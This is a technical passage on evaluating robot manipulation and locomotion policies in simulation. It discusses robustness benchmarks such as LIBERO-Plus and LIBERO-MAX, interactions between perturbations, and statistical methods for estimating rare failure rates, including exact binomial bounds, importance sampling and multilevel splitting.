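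On average across all ten models, moving the camera lowered performance by 62 percentage points, changing the starting pose by 60, distorting the image by 40, and changing the light and changing the layout by 30 each. Rewording the instruction lowered it by 25 points and changing the background by 23. Moving the camera lowered performance more than changing the light did for every model, and changing the starting pose lowered it more than changing the light did for eight of the ten.

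This ranking depends on the size of the changes. Fei and colleagues describe them as modest, but some doubled the camera's distance or moved it up to 75 degrees around the scene. Few robots would face that in use unless someone remounted the camera. Light from lamps and windows changes every day, so it could still cause more failures over a year even if it lowers performance less.

### Why some policies tolerate changes in light

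A policy can tolerate changes to an input because it barely uses that input. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with a blank language instruction as with the original one. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the butter" in one test, the arm still picked up the soup.

To test whether something similar explained the small drops in success when the light changed, the team replaced camera images with black frames. With every camera blacked out, success fell almost to zero, so the policies did rely on the images. When the team blacked out only the scene camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still had success rates of 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3%. Fei and colleagues conclude that changes in light affect the scene camera's view a lot but the wrist camera's close view only a little.

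OpenVLA-OFT's results fit this explanation. Changes in lighting lowered its score by 11 points with the wrist camera and 27 points without it. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which have only a scene camera, lost 72, 57 and 50 points.

The evidence is still indirect. The blackout shows that a wrist camera is enough for many tasks, but not that its image stays stable when the light changes. A direct test would change the light in one camera's image at a time. The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT were also trained separately, so they may differ in more than their cameras.

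The detailed scores on the final 10,030 tasks, where light tests were slightly easier for these models, complicate the explanation further. In changed light, OpenVLA-OFT scored 88.7% with the wrist camera and 76.8% without it. Almost all of this gap came from the Long suite, where it scored 89.4% with the wrist camera and 46.0% without it. On the Object suite, the version without the wrist camera did better, at 85.9% against 73.7%. That version also solved 90.7% of the Long tasks when only the background changed, so task length can't explain its poor score on them in changed light.

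In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on the wrist camera in a much larger set of simulated rooms. They tested π0.5, a successor to π0, on picking up objects. Covering the wrist camera cut its success rate to 2%, and covering the scene camera cut it to 20%. Varying the intensity of the light had little effect. The team suggests this is because the policy's training images already included random changes in appearance, a standard technique called image augmentation. The policy's reliance on the wrist camera is another possible explanation, and both could be true. The test varied only the light's intensity, so it provides little evidence about the effects of shadows or coloured light.

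Kim and colleagues also list LIBERO among the simulators without realistic rendering, though they are comparing it with their own product. Realistic rendering matters for light tests because a policy can cope with crude simulated shadows and still fail in real ones. Kim and colleagues' scores for picking up objects closely track real trials, but this agreement doesn't validate the light test.

### Two changes at once

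The wet, dim ramp combines several difficulties, so a tester also needs to know whether two changes together lower the success rate more than their separate effects would predict. Fei and colleagues measure this with a covariance calculated from the success rates under four conditions: no change, change A only, change B only, and both changes.

Suppose a hypothetical robot arm succeeds 95% of the time with no change, 60% in dim light, 60% with a moved camera, and 20% with both changes. Over 1,000 episodes in each condition, it succeeds 2,350 times (950 + 600 + 600 + 200).

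- The share of successes that had both changes is 200 / 2,350 = 0.085.
- The share that had dim light, with or without a moved camera, is 800 / 2,350 = 0.340.
- The share that had a moved camera, with or without dim light, is also 0.340.

The covariance is the first share minus the product of the other two:

0.085 − 0.340 × 0.340 = −0.03.

A negative value means that the combination is harder than the single changes would suggest. With s for the success rates, the definition simplifies to

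covariance = (s_both × s_none − s_A × s_B) / (s_none + s_A + s_B + s_both)².

The result is zero when s_both equals s_A × s_B / s_none. In the example, this would happen if the arm succeeded 38% of the time under both changes (0.60 × 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.38), almost twice its actual rate.

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on six kinds of change, excluding language, with 2,000 trials for each kind and for each of the 15 pairs. The covariance was negative for all 15 pairs and statistically significant at the 5% level for 12. The other three pairs combined light with layout, background or starting pose.

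Changing the light and moving the camera together reduced success more than their separate effects would predict. The policy succeeded in 82.1% of trials with changed light, 57.3% with a moved camera and 39.7% with both. If its success rate without changes was 97.1%, as in the main results, the rate with both would have been 48% had the two not interacted. Changed light and image distortion, which would often occur together in dim surroundings, gave a success rate of 54.0%, compared with the 60% expected without an interaction.

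With 15 tests, some results can look significant by chance. The strict Bonferroni correction for this leaves five significant pairs, including light with camera. The sign of an interaction can also depend on how the interaction is defined. Changing the starting pose lowered the success rate by about 58 percentage points and distorting the image lowered it by about 26, so subtracting both drops gives an expected rate of 13.5% for the pair. The actual rate was 22.2%, which is above that figure but below the 29% implied by a covariance of zero.

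OpenVLA-OFT passed most tests that changed only the light and more than half of those that only moved the camera, but it failed about 60% of tests that did both. Testing each condition separately would have given little indication of this, which is why some test plans include pairs of conditions.

### Better scores, with and without training on the changes

Policies have improved a great deal on LIBERO-Plus since 2025, and one way to do this is to train on the kinds of change the benchmark tests. Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's recorded arm movements in altered scenes, kept the runs that succeeded, and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 of them. The training scenes were separate from the test scenes but similar to them. For example, their camera angles differed by 5 degrees.

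Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With a changed starting pose, which the new training data did not include, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. At least in this experiment, the benefit was mostly limited to the kinds of change in the training data. Success under changed light was already 92.7%, which left little room for improvement, and it rose to 94.9%.

Many later papers report results without such training. *DIVA* (2026) describes the official zero-shot rule, under which a policy may train on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations but not on LIBERO-Plus data. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5% under this rule, *CIALLO* (2026) 80.8%, *RoboSeed* (2026) 80.0% and *X-World* (2026) 76.5%. The first three beat the 79.5% that OpenVLA-OFT reached after training on LIBERO-Plus data.

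*ΔWAM* (2026) reports the highest of these late-2026 totals, 87.8%. Its model was trained on "the official demonstrations", which could mean LIBERO's original data or LIBERO-Plus's altered scenes. The model's modest score with moved cameras suggests the original data, but this is a guess. *ΔWAM* also reports 85.7% for π0.5. *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair* (2026) reports 85.0% for its own system and 85.5% for another called GAM.

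| Policy | Training on LIBERO-Plus changes | Total | Light | Camera | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites (2025) | no | 67.9 | 92.7 | 55.6 | 21.7 |
| The same, with extra training (2025) | yes, but not starting pose | 79.5 | 94.9 | 92.8 | 30.3 |
| *MachEmbodied-U0* | no | 82.5 | 97.6 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| *RoboSeed* | no | 80.0 | 94.9 | 65.7 | 60.8 |
| *Leap-VLA* (2026) | no | 69.2 | 53.5 | 77.2 | 68.4 |
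| *ΔWAM* | unclear | 87.8 | 86.8 | 60.9 | 96.2 |

Newer policies trained without any LIBERO-Plus data cope far better with unfamiliar starting poses, but none of those in the table matches the specially trained OpenVLA-OFT when the camera is moved. A zero-shot policy may still have seen varied light during training, either in thousands of hours of video from other places or in augmented images.

*Leap-VLA* shows that changing light is not always a mild test. It failed almost half of the light tests, although it handled moved cameras better than *MachEmbodied-U0*. The paper's explanation is that the policy relies on shape and motion but has adapted too closely to the brightness and colours in its training images. A developer who chose tests using only other policies' average results might have skipped the light tests, which this policy needed most.

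*CaPtain* (2026) compares LIBERO-Plus scores with scores on ordinary LIBERO. Most of the policies in its survey reach 94–99% on LIBERO and keep between 20% and 87% of that success on LIBERO-Plus. Its own 4-billion-parameter model, which controls the robot by writing programs and was given no LIBERO demonstrations, keeps 90%, but its LIBERO score is lower to begin with.

Small differences between total scores mean little, because with one trial for each of the 10,030 tasks, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way from chance alone. *ELMO* (2026) also reports that some instructions in the test files contain leftover labels naming the change to the camera or starting pose, so a camera test can accidentally test language as well. *ELMO* removes these labels before testing, and a comparison is fair only if both sides handle them the same way.

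### Changes in the middle of an episode

In all of these tests the new condition is present from the start, but a real lamp can fail while the arm is reaching for a cup. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests changes during a task, using 8,000 cases and fourteen policies. Each case pairs an undisturbed run with one in which the simulator replays the same actions until the gripper comes within 18 cm of the relevant object, then changes the scene, and the policy has to continue from there. Because the two runs are identical until the change, a difference in outcome is due to it.

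There are 1,000 cases for each of eight changes: brighter or darker light, image noise, a shifted camera, different image colours, a moved target, a moved destination, extra objects, and an obstacle in the way. Of the 8,000 cases, 5,600 come from LIBERO-Plus and 2,400 from LIBERO-PRO, a related benchmark that tests whether policies have merely memorized LIBERO's tasks. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) lists four of LIBERO-PRO's changes: a new task in a familiar scene, swapped object positions, a reworded instruction, and restyled objects.

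LIBERO-PRO also has a category for visual noise and glare, which covers one of the effects missing from LIBERO-Plus. One of the fourteen policies, Fast-WAM, failed every case in this category, even when nothing changed during the episode. MolmoAct2, the most successful policy overall, completed 86.6% of the undisturbed runs from LIBERO-Plus and 65.7% of those from LIBERO-PRO.

Changes during the episode cut every policy's overall success rate, by between 11.0 and 25.7 points. Changing the light had the smallest effect of the eight changes for twelve of the fourteen policies. Its effect ranged from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 7.6. Image noise lowered success rates by 17.3 to 67.9 points, and Fast-WAM fell from 43.4% to 0.3%. The light test changed the light's strength but not its direction or colour, while the noise test added heavy random grain and a black patch over 8% or 16% of the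 image. Real dim light may still be harmful, since it would also bring some of the noise.

Simple image repair recovered part of the loss. Zhang and colleagues added a program that filled in the black patches and smoothed the grain before one policy, X-VLA, received the images. Over 300 noise cases, the repair raised the policy's success rate from 40.7% to 47.7%. In undisturbed runs, the rate was about 67% with or without the repair.

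The team also ran the camera cases with the camera shifted from the start. X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of undisturbed runs, 12.4% when the camera shifted halfway and 1.3% when it was shifted from the start. For π0.5 the figures were 79.5%, 55.3% and 51.3%. Changing the conditions at the start can make a test harder than changing them later, because the policy has to do more of the task under the new conditions. But of the 480 cases that π0.5 solved both undisturbed and with the camera shifted from the start, it failed 48 when the shift came halfway. Tests that only change conditions at the start can therefore miss failures caused by sudden changes.

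It is still unclear whether all 8,000 cases are fair tests. Automatic checks confirmed that the simulated objects were stable, properly supported, visible and within the workspace. They also confirmed that the change altered the image and caused no new unrelated collisions. These checks don't prove that a robot can still finish the task or that the scene looks natural. Zhang and colleagues planned to have people check whether the tasks were still possible, but this review is incomplete.

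Successful runs offer partial evidence that a benchmark's cases are possible, because a case that any policy completes must be possible. *Leap-VLA* solved 53.3% of the hardest tasks in LIBERO-Plus. The four models that Fei and colleagues used to grade difficulty had solved none of these tasks. The remaining tasks may all be possible but very hard, or some may be impossible.

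## Sampling conditions and estimating how often the robot fails

A simulator can run any combination of ground, friction and light, so a tester has to choose which ones to try. The choice affects which failures turn up and whether the share of failed runs indicates how often the robot will fail at work. Estimating that rate requires the deployment distribution, which is how often each combination would occur in use.

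### Grids, random draws and Latin hypercubes

Suppose a tester has time for only nine runs of the ramp robot, and varies the bump height from 0 to 30 mm and the friction coefficient, mu, from 0.2 to 1.0.

A grid tests every combination of a few fixed values of each parameter. Bumps of 5, 15 and 25 mm and friction coefficients of 0.33, 0.60 and 0.87 make nine scenarios. The results are easy to read and repeat, but the nine runs cover only three friction values, so they would miss a failure that occurs whenever the coefficient is below 0.28.

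Random sampling picks both values again for every run. A tenth of the friction range lies below 0.28, so nine runs have a 61% chance of including at least one floor that slippery. Random draws also clump, so any given ninth of the range has a 35% chance of getting no runs.

Latin hypercube sampling prevents those gaps. The program cuts each range into nine equal slices and draws one value from each slice. It then shuffles the friction values and the bump heights separately and pairs them off. The lowest friction slice runs from 0.20 to 0.29, so one run always has a friction value in that range, and that value has a 90% chance of being below 0.28.

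| Plan for nine runs | Friction values tried | Chance of a run with mu below 0.28 | Chance of a run with friction in its lowest ninth and the bump in its tallest ninth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grid | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 9 | 61% | 11% |
| Latin hypercube | 9 | 90% | 11% |

Latin hypercube sampling is much better than random sampling at finding a failure that depends on one parameter, but hardly better at finding one that needs two extreme values together, because it spreads out each parameter separately.

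All three plans become less practical as parameters are added. A grid with ten values for each of eight parameters has 100 million scenarios, which would take five years to run at 1.6 seconds each. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that plans designed to fill the space evenly also fail to scale to many dimensions. With eight parameters, even 20,000 runs provide only about three for each combination of low, medium and high values.

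The scale on which a parameter is sampled matters too. If a program draws mu evenly between 0.05 and 1.2, about 17% of the runs have a mu below 0.245. If it draws the logarithm of mu evenly over the same range, half of the runs fall below that value. A tester who cares about slippery floors may prefer the logarithm, but switching to it will change the overall share of failures for the same robot.

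### How many runs it takes

A robot that fails in one episode out of 10,000 will usually look perfect in a test of 1,000 random runs. If r is the failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

If a robot fails on average once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has just under a 10% chance of producing at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes 29,956 runs. A simulator that needs 1.6 seconds per run would finish them in about 13 hours. At the pace of Pantograph's six real robots, the same test would take more than nine months.

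One failure is also too few to estimate a rate. The random error in a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 100 failures. If the robot fails once in 10,000 runs, that requires about a million runs.

When there are few failures or none, a tester can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use the exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, to decide whether to accept a policy whose supplier keeps its workings secret. After k failures in n runs, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate r_max at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

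sum over j from 0 to k of C(n, j) × r_max^j × (1 − r_max)^(n − j) = 0.05.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n runs fail. If there were no failures, only one term remains, and the equation becomes (1 − r_max)^n = 0.05. The solution is

r_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the bound to 0.47%, and two raise it to 0.63%. For trial counts more typical of real robots, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. A bound of one in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean runs, as before, because the equation is the same.

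The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of the n runs that failed. If no runs fail, s and the margin are both zero, which wrongly implies that the robot can never fail. GS and colleagues reject such approximations because their errors are worst when the true rate is close to 0 or 1.

They accept a policy only if the upper bound on its failure rate is below the highest rate the buyer can tolerate. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the policy needs 59 runs with no failures, or 93 runs with one. They count an episode as failed if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. If missed goals didn't count, a policy could get a perfect safety record by ending every episode immediately.

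GS and colleagues also compute the bound at each point on a grid of sensor and motor noise to map the conditions in which the policy is reliable. At 95% confidence, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so a map with 100 points may include several that look safer than they are.

The exact interval assumes that the runs are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate in a simulator. Suppose a tester makes 20 terrain maps and runs the robot 50 times on each, with no failures. If the shape of the map largely decides whether the robot falls, the test contains about 20 independent results, not 1,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 13.9% than to 0.3%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, similarly says that for unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters more than the number of attempts. Runs from a grid or a Latin hypercube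 are not independent either, so the exact interval does not strictly apply to them.

Many robot benchmarks use too few runs to support the comparisons people draw from them. The chip maker NVIDIA calculates that a 90% success rate over 70 runs is compatible with a true rate from 80.5% to 95.9%, while 1,030 runs narrow the range to 88.0–91.8%. NVIDIA's own benchmark, described in *RoboLab* (2026), runs ten episodes per task. For a task with a success rate near 50%, this leaves a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way, so *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about single tasks.

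Comparing two policies takes more runs still. According to *Physical AI*, reliably distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials of each policy. The survey also describes a sequential test, which checks results as they come in and can stop early, saving up to 32% of the trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* says that a test that stops early needs a confidence sequence, a kind of interval that allows for repeated checking, rather than an ordinary confidence interval.

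### Concentrating runs where success turns into failure

A tester learns little from most random runs, because their conditions make the robot almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) therefore uses some of its runs to test conditions between these extremes. Kim works for AgentAI, the company that offers ROBOGATE.

The tested policy is a scripted program that picks up an object and places it within 3 cm of a target. The parameters for a Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper are:

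- friction coefficient, from 0.05 to 1.2
- mass, from 0.05 to 2.0 kg
- size, from 2 to 12 cm
- how far the centre of mass is off centre
- error in the arm's joint positions
- number of obstacles, from none to five
- shape of the object
- where the object lies

The campaign began with 20,000 Latin hypercube runs, half with the Franka and half with a UR5e arm. The UR5e has a suction gripper, and its runs varied only five parameters, none of them friction. The Franka succeeded in 33.3% of its runs and the UR5e in 74.3%.

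For the next 10,000 runs, all with the Franka, the program split the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins. It kept the part of each range where 30–70% of the earlier runs had succeeded, and drew new scenarios from the region where these parts overlapped. It also reserved 30% of the new runs for objects of at least 0.5 kg with mu below 0.3, where success fell fastest. The Franka succeeded in 63.9% of these 10,000 runs. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

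The method for finding the boundary is crude because the success rate in a friction bin averages over all the other parameters. A rate of 50% might mean that the robot nearly always succeeds with light objects and nearly always fails with heavy ones. Kim reports that the new runs achieved 31.1% coverage of the 30–70% zone, although sampling evenly within the narrowed ranges should have given about 40%.

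The evidence that the extra runs helped is also weak. Kim fitted a model that predicts failure from the parameters, and measured how often it gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.754 with the first 10,000 Franka runs and 0.780 with all 20,000. Doubling the data might have raised the score as much wherever the new runs were sampled. The paper also gives 0.754 as the score for 20,000 evenly spread runs, but only 10,000 of the Franka runs were evenly spread.

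A simpler model uses only friction and mass. With m for the mass in kilograms, it predicts that the Franka succeeds half the time when

mu = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

For a 0.5 kg object, the boundary is at mu = (1.469 + 0.210) / (3.691 − 0.700) = 1.679 / 2.991 ≈ 0.56.

| Mass | mu needed for 50% success |
|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 0.43 |
| 0.5 kg | 0.56 |
| 1.0 kg | 0.82 |
| 1.4 kg | 1.19 |

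The paper's text gives 0.62 for a 1 kg object, which does not match its equation. The boundary leaves the tested range just above 1.4 kg, so the model predicts that the arm will fail more often than not with heavier objects, whatever their friction.

Doubling the mass from 0.5 to 1 kg raises the boundary by only 47%, and the equation gives a required mu of 0.40 even for an object that weighs almost nothing. If slipping were the only cause of failure and the grip were constant, Coulomb's law would make the required friction proportional to the mass. Many of the failures therefore evidently had other causes, such as obstacles or errors in the joint positions. The equation averages over these causes in the proportions that occurred in the two rounds of runs, so a different sampling plan could give a different boundary.

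A 50% boundary is not a safe limit either. Kim suggests deploying the arm only where the friction coefficient mu is above 0.49, the value at which success crosses 50% across all masses, but ROBOGATE's own pass mark is 92%. For a 0.5 kg object, the friction and mass model predicts 92% success only at a mu of 1.38, higher than any value tested.

Kim also tested seven vision-language-action models on 68 scenarios in the same simulator, Isaac Sim. All seven scored 0%, while the scripted program scored 100%. One of the models, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 that Kim trained on data from the LIBERO benchmark, had succeeded in 97.65% of LIBERO's tasks, which run in MuJoCo. Kim concludes that scores on academic benchmarks do not predict whether a model is ready for industry.

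The result is weak evidence about edge cases, because the models also failed the 20 of 68 scenarios that were ordinary, with standard objects, standard light and central positions. If a policy scores zero in good light, testing it in dim light cannot show whether darkness hurts its performance. The move to Isaac Sim changed the rendering, the objects, the camera and the contact physics at once. A program also had to convert the models' outputs into arm movements. Kim suspects that a mismatch in the scale of those movements explains why one model, SmolVLA, collided with something in 66 of its 68 runs. A fairer test would first adapt each model to the new simulator until it could do the ordinary tasks, and then vary the conditions.

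### Testing rare conditions more often, then correcting for it

A tester who runs mostly slippery floors will see more falls than the robot's users will. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight, which is small if the test plan includes that scenario more often than it occurs in use:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of w(x) × f(x) over all N runs, where w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

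Here x is the scenario, and f(x) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it did not. The deployment distribution p(x) is how often the scenario occurs in use, and q(x) is how often the tester runs it. The method gives the correct failure rate on average, because multiplying q(x) by the weight p(x)/q(x) gives p(x). This holds only if q(x) is above zero for every scenario in which the robot could fail.

A hypothetical robot meets low friction in 1% of its episodes. It falls in 5% of those episodes and in 0.01% of the rest. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01%, or about 0.06%. The tester does 10,000 runs, half of them at low friction.

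| Floor | Share of use | Share of tests | Weight | Average falls in 5,000 runs | Falls after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low friction | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 250 | 5.0 |
| All others | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The raw share of failures is 250.5 in 10,000, or 2.5%, which is about 40 times the true rate of 0.06%. After weighting, the total is 6 in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

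In this example, 10,000 weighted runs are about as precise as 29,000 ordinary ones. The gain isn't larger because each fall on an ordinary floor counts as almost two falls, so a single one raises the estimate from about 0.05% to 0.07%. The best split would put only 18% of the runs at low friction, making 10,000 runs about as precise as 41,000 ordinary ones. A tester who mainly wants to know the 5% fall rate at low friction would still benefit from a larger share of low-friction runs.

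Weights also complicate the upper bound. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, point out that the exact binomial interval no longer applies, because a weighted failure can count as 0.02 or 1.98 and not just as 1. They keep the weights under control with a defensive mixture. A share α of the runs comes from the suspected failure region and the rest from the deployment distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). Their upper bound on the failure rate is then

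average + √(2V × ln(2/β) / N) + 7 × ln(2/β) × W / (3(N − 1)),

where the average and the variance V are those of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight, and β is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong.

With this guarantee, weighted sampling can give a looser bound than ordinary sampling. For the invented robot, with 10,000 runs and β at 5%, the weighted bound is about 0.27%, more than four times the estimate. Ordinary sampling with six falls in 10,000 runs would give an exact bound of 0.12%. Most of the looseness comes from the last term, which shrinks quickly as N grows. With a million runs of a simulated drone and a β of one in a million, Dietrich and colleagues got a bound of 1.38% from weighted runs and 1.43% from ordinary ones, when the true rate was about 1.37%. The weighted bound was tighter, though failures that occur in more than 1% of runs are not very rare.

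He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used importance sampling to estimate how often a simulated Unitree Go2 walking robot failed when crossing bumps and hollows of up to 10 cm. The terrain was chosen from 10,000 combinations of position, width and height. A small network trained on earlier runs scored how risky each combination was at that moment, and the program picked risky ones more often. From 119,990 runs, weighted to correct for this oversampling, they estimated that the original policy failed 3.58 times in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling needs about 2,800 runs per failure. After further training that focused on risky terrain, and with a switch between the old and new policies, the estimate fell to 1.47 in 10,000.

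The same team tested a real arm that put a banana on a plate. They ran 50 weighted trials, and estimated failure rates of 11.15% for the original policy and 3.72% for the improved one. The 95% intervals, 6.2–16.7% and 1.3–6.6%, overlap slightly. A common way to judge such a test is its effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which equals the number of trials if all the weights are the same. For the 50 banana trials it was 12.44, so a few trials with large weights dominated the total. The formula ignores which trials failed, so it is only a rough guide to the precision of the failure rate.

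Weights are harder to manage when the tester changes conditions at every step, as He and colleagues did with the bumps, because an episode's weight is the product of its steps' weights. If each of 30 steps has a weight of either 0.8 or 1.2, the episode's weight can range from 0.001 to 237. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, say that earlier forms of importance sampling did not scale to long episodes with many possible states. They propose choosing disturbances based on the system's current state. Setting the friction once at the start of an episode avoids the problem because there is only one weight.

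A tester also has to know roughly which conditions cause failures before testing them more often. The cross-entropy method finds them by sampling runs from a distribution close to the deployment distribution, shifting it towards the worst 1–20% of runs, and repeating. Another approach is to look for failures in older versions of the same policy, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* says fail more easily but in related ways. Search programs use each result to find the next failure, often without estimating the failure rate.

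If the guess about where failures lie is incomplete, the estimate can be wrong and still look precise. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that importance sampling can miss the less likely kinds of failure when there are several separate kinds. Suppose the invented robot also falls when low sun shines into its camera. A test plan that concentrates on wet floors may include no runs with low sun, and 250 falls on wet floors would then give a steady estimate that is too low. The defensive mixture helps because it draws some runs at their ordinary frequencies, but those runs find rare glare no faster than ordinary random testing.

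### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting does not require the tester to guess where the failures are. It requires a measure of how close each run came to failing. For a walking robot this could be the lowest height of its body during the episode. With the A1's limit of 28 cm for a fall, a tester might set levels at 37, 34, 31 and 28 cm. The probability of a fall is then a product:

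P(below 28) = P(below 37) × P(below 34 given below 37) × P(below 31 given below 34) × P(below 28 given below 31).

If each of the four probabilities is 10%, the product is one in 10,000, yet each one is large enough to estimate from a modest number of runs. The survey of black-box methods sets out the procedure:

1. Run 1,000 episodes drawn from the deployment distribution and sort them by lowest body height.
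2. Keep the 100 that came closest to a fall. The height that separates them from the rest is the first level.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 again.
4. Change each copy slightly, by altering its friction or the timing of a push, and rerun it. Keep the change only if the robot still drops below the level. The rule for accepting changes also has to preserve how likely each scenario is in use.
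5. Sort the new episodes and repeat until the level reaches 28 cm, then multiply the shares.

In the ideal case, 1,000 runs at each of four levels would estimate the one-in-10,000 rate with a typical error of about 19%. Ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 runs for the same precision. Real savings are smaller because copies of an episode resemble each other until each has had several small changes. With ten changes per copy, the total rises from 4,000 runs to 31,000.

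*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) copies runs differently, in a simulator for self-driving cars. It copies a risky run only up to the moment it crossed the level, then simulates the rest again. A tester could do the same with a stumbling robot, provided there is some randomness after that moment, such as sensor noise or pushes. Otherwise every copy ends in exactly the same way.

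If the levels are too far apart, no run reaches the next one, and if they are too close together, the extra stages waste runs. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) reports that efficiency depends strongly on where the levels lie. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, proposed an adaptive method because testers often do not know a system well enough to place the levels beforehand. Keeping the closest tenth of runs, as in the procedure above, is one way to place them adaptively.

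No choice of levels helps if the measure doesn't change as the robot gets closer to failing. A robot that walks at full height until it steps off the edge of the ramp never comes close to 28 cm before it falls. Each stage would select the runs with the deepest crouch, which may have nothing to do with the edge. Including each foot's distance from the edge in the measure would fix this case, but the tester has to think of including it.

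### Where the frequencies come from

Ordinary random sampling, importance sampling and multilevel splitting all estimate a failure rate for a stated deployment distribution. If that distribution is wrong, more runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct the resulting error.

The invented robot's failure rate depends heavily on how often it meets low friction. If low friction occurs in 3% of episodes instead of 1%, the failure rate rises from 0.06% to 0.16% under the same policy. Measuring the share of low-friction episodes requires real observations. If an operator checks the floor on 1,000 crossings and finds low friction on 10 of them, the exact 95% interval for the share runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. The robot's failure rate could therefore be between 0.03% and 0.10%, even if the simulated failure rates on each floor are perfectly accurate.

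Combinations of conditions are harder to measure than single conditions. Latin hypercube sampling usually treats parameters as independent, but Kim acknowledges that some, such as mass and size, tend to rise together. On the factory ramp, someone may hose the floor only at night, when most of the lamps are off. If 1% of crossings are wet and 10% are dark, a plan that treats the two as independent makes 0.1% of its runs both wet and dark, but the real share could be 1%.

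Recent research on robots mostly takes the distribution of deployment conditions as given. Dietrich and colleagues assume that the tester can calculate how likely every scenario is, and DNV, one of whose researchers worked on that study, says the resulting guarantee holds only if the assumed distribution and the simulator are good enough. The pool of candidate scenarios used by He and colleagues need not match actual use, as they warn. Their failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000 is for an even mix of artificial bumps, and a factory or a forest would have its own rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), which combines real and simulated trials, also defines performance as an average over a distribution of real environments. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) reweights simulated results towards the conditions a policy meets in reality,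 and reports predictions at least as good as those from the simulator alone.

A tester who does not know how often each condition occurs can still report a failure rate for each one, and each site can combine these rates using its own frequencies. Suppose a robot fails on 5% of crossings when the floor is wet and friction is low, and on 0.01% of other crossings. In a warehouse where one crossing in 1,000 is wet, it would fail about once in 6,700 crossings. In a food factory that hoses its floor, making three crossings in ten wet, it would fail about once in 66.

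## Searching for the conditions that make a robot fail

A buyer wants to know how often a robot will fail, but the developer who has to fix it needs examples of failures, even ones caused by rare conditions. Search programs can find these examples faster than random sampling because they use the result of each run to choose the next one. As with any test plan that favours dangerous scenarios, the raw share of failed runs does not show how often the robot will fail in use.

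### Changing a test until it gets harder

The simplest search makes a slight change to a scenario (a mutation) and keeps it if the robot comes closer to failing. This invented search on the ramp again measures closeness by the robot's lowest body height, and a height below 28 cm counts as a fall.

| Run | Bump | mu | Lowest body height | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 mm | 0.50 | 36 cm | starting point |
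| 2 | 20 mm | 0.50 | 35 cm | keep the change |
| 3 | 20 mm | 0.60 | 36 cm | go back to run 2 |
| 4 | 20 mm | 0.35 | 31 cm | keep the change |
| 5 | 24 mm | 0.30 | 27 cm | fall |

A rule that recorded only falls would have given the same result for the first four runs, so the program would have had no basis for choosing between the changes.

Mutation can get stuck at a scenario that no small change makes worse, even if a very different scenario would cause a fall. Evolutionary search lowers this risk by keeping a group of scenarios, mutating the most promising ones and dropping the rest.

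Software testers have long used a related technique called fuzzing, which feeds a program many random inputs and uses earlier results to guide later inputs. In about 2021, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan's *Fuzzing Mobile Robot Environments for Fast and Automated Crash Detection* adapted it to the Husky, a four-wheeled robot about a metre long. The robot had to drive out of one U-shaped obstacle and into another. Varying the obstacles' sizes and the second one's position and direction gave 5,184 scenarios.

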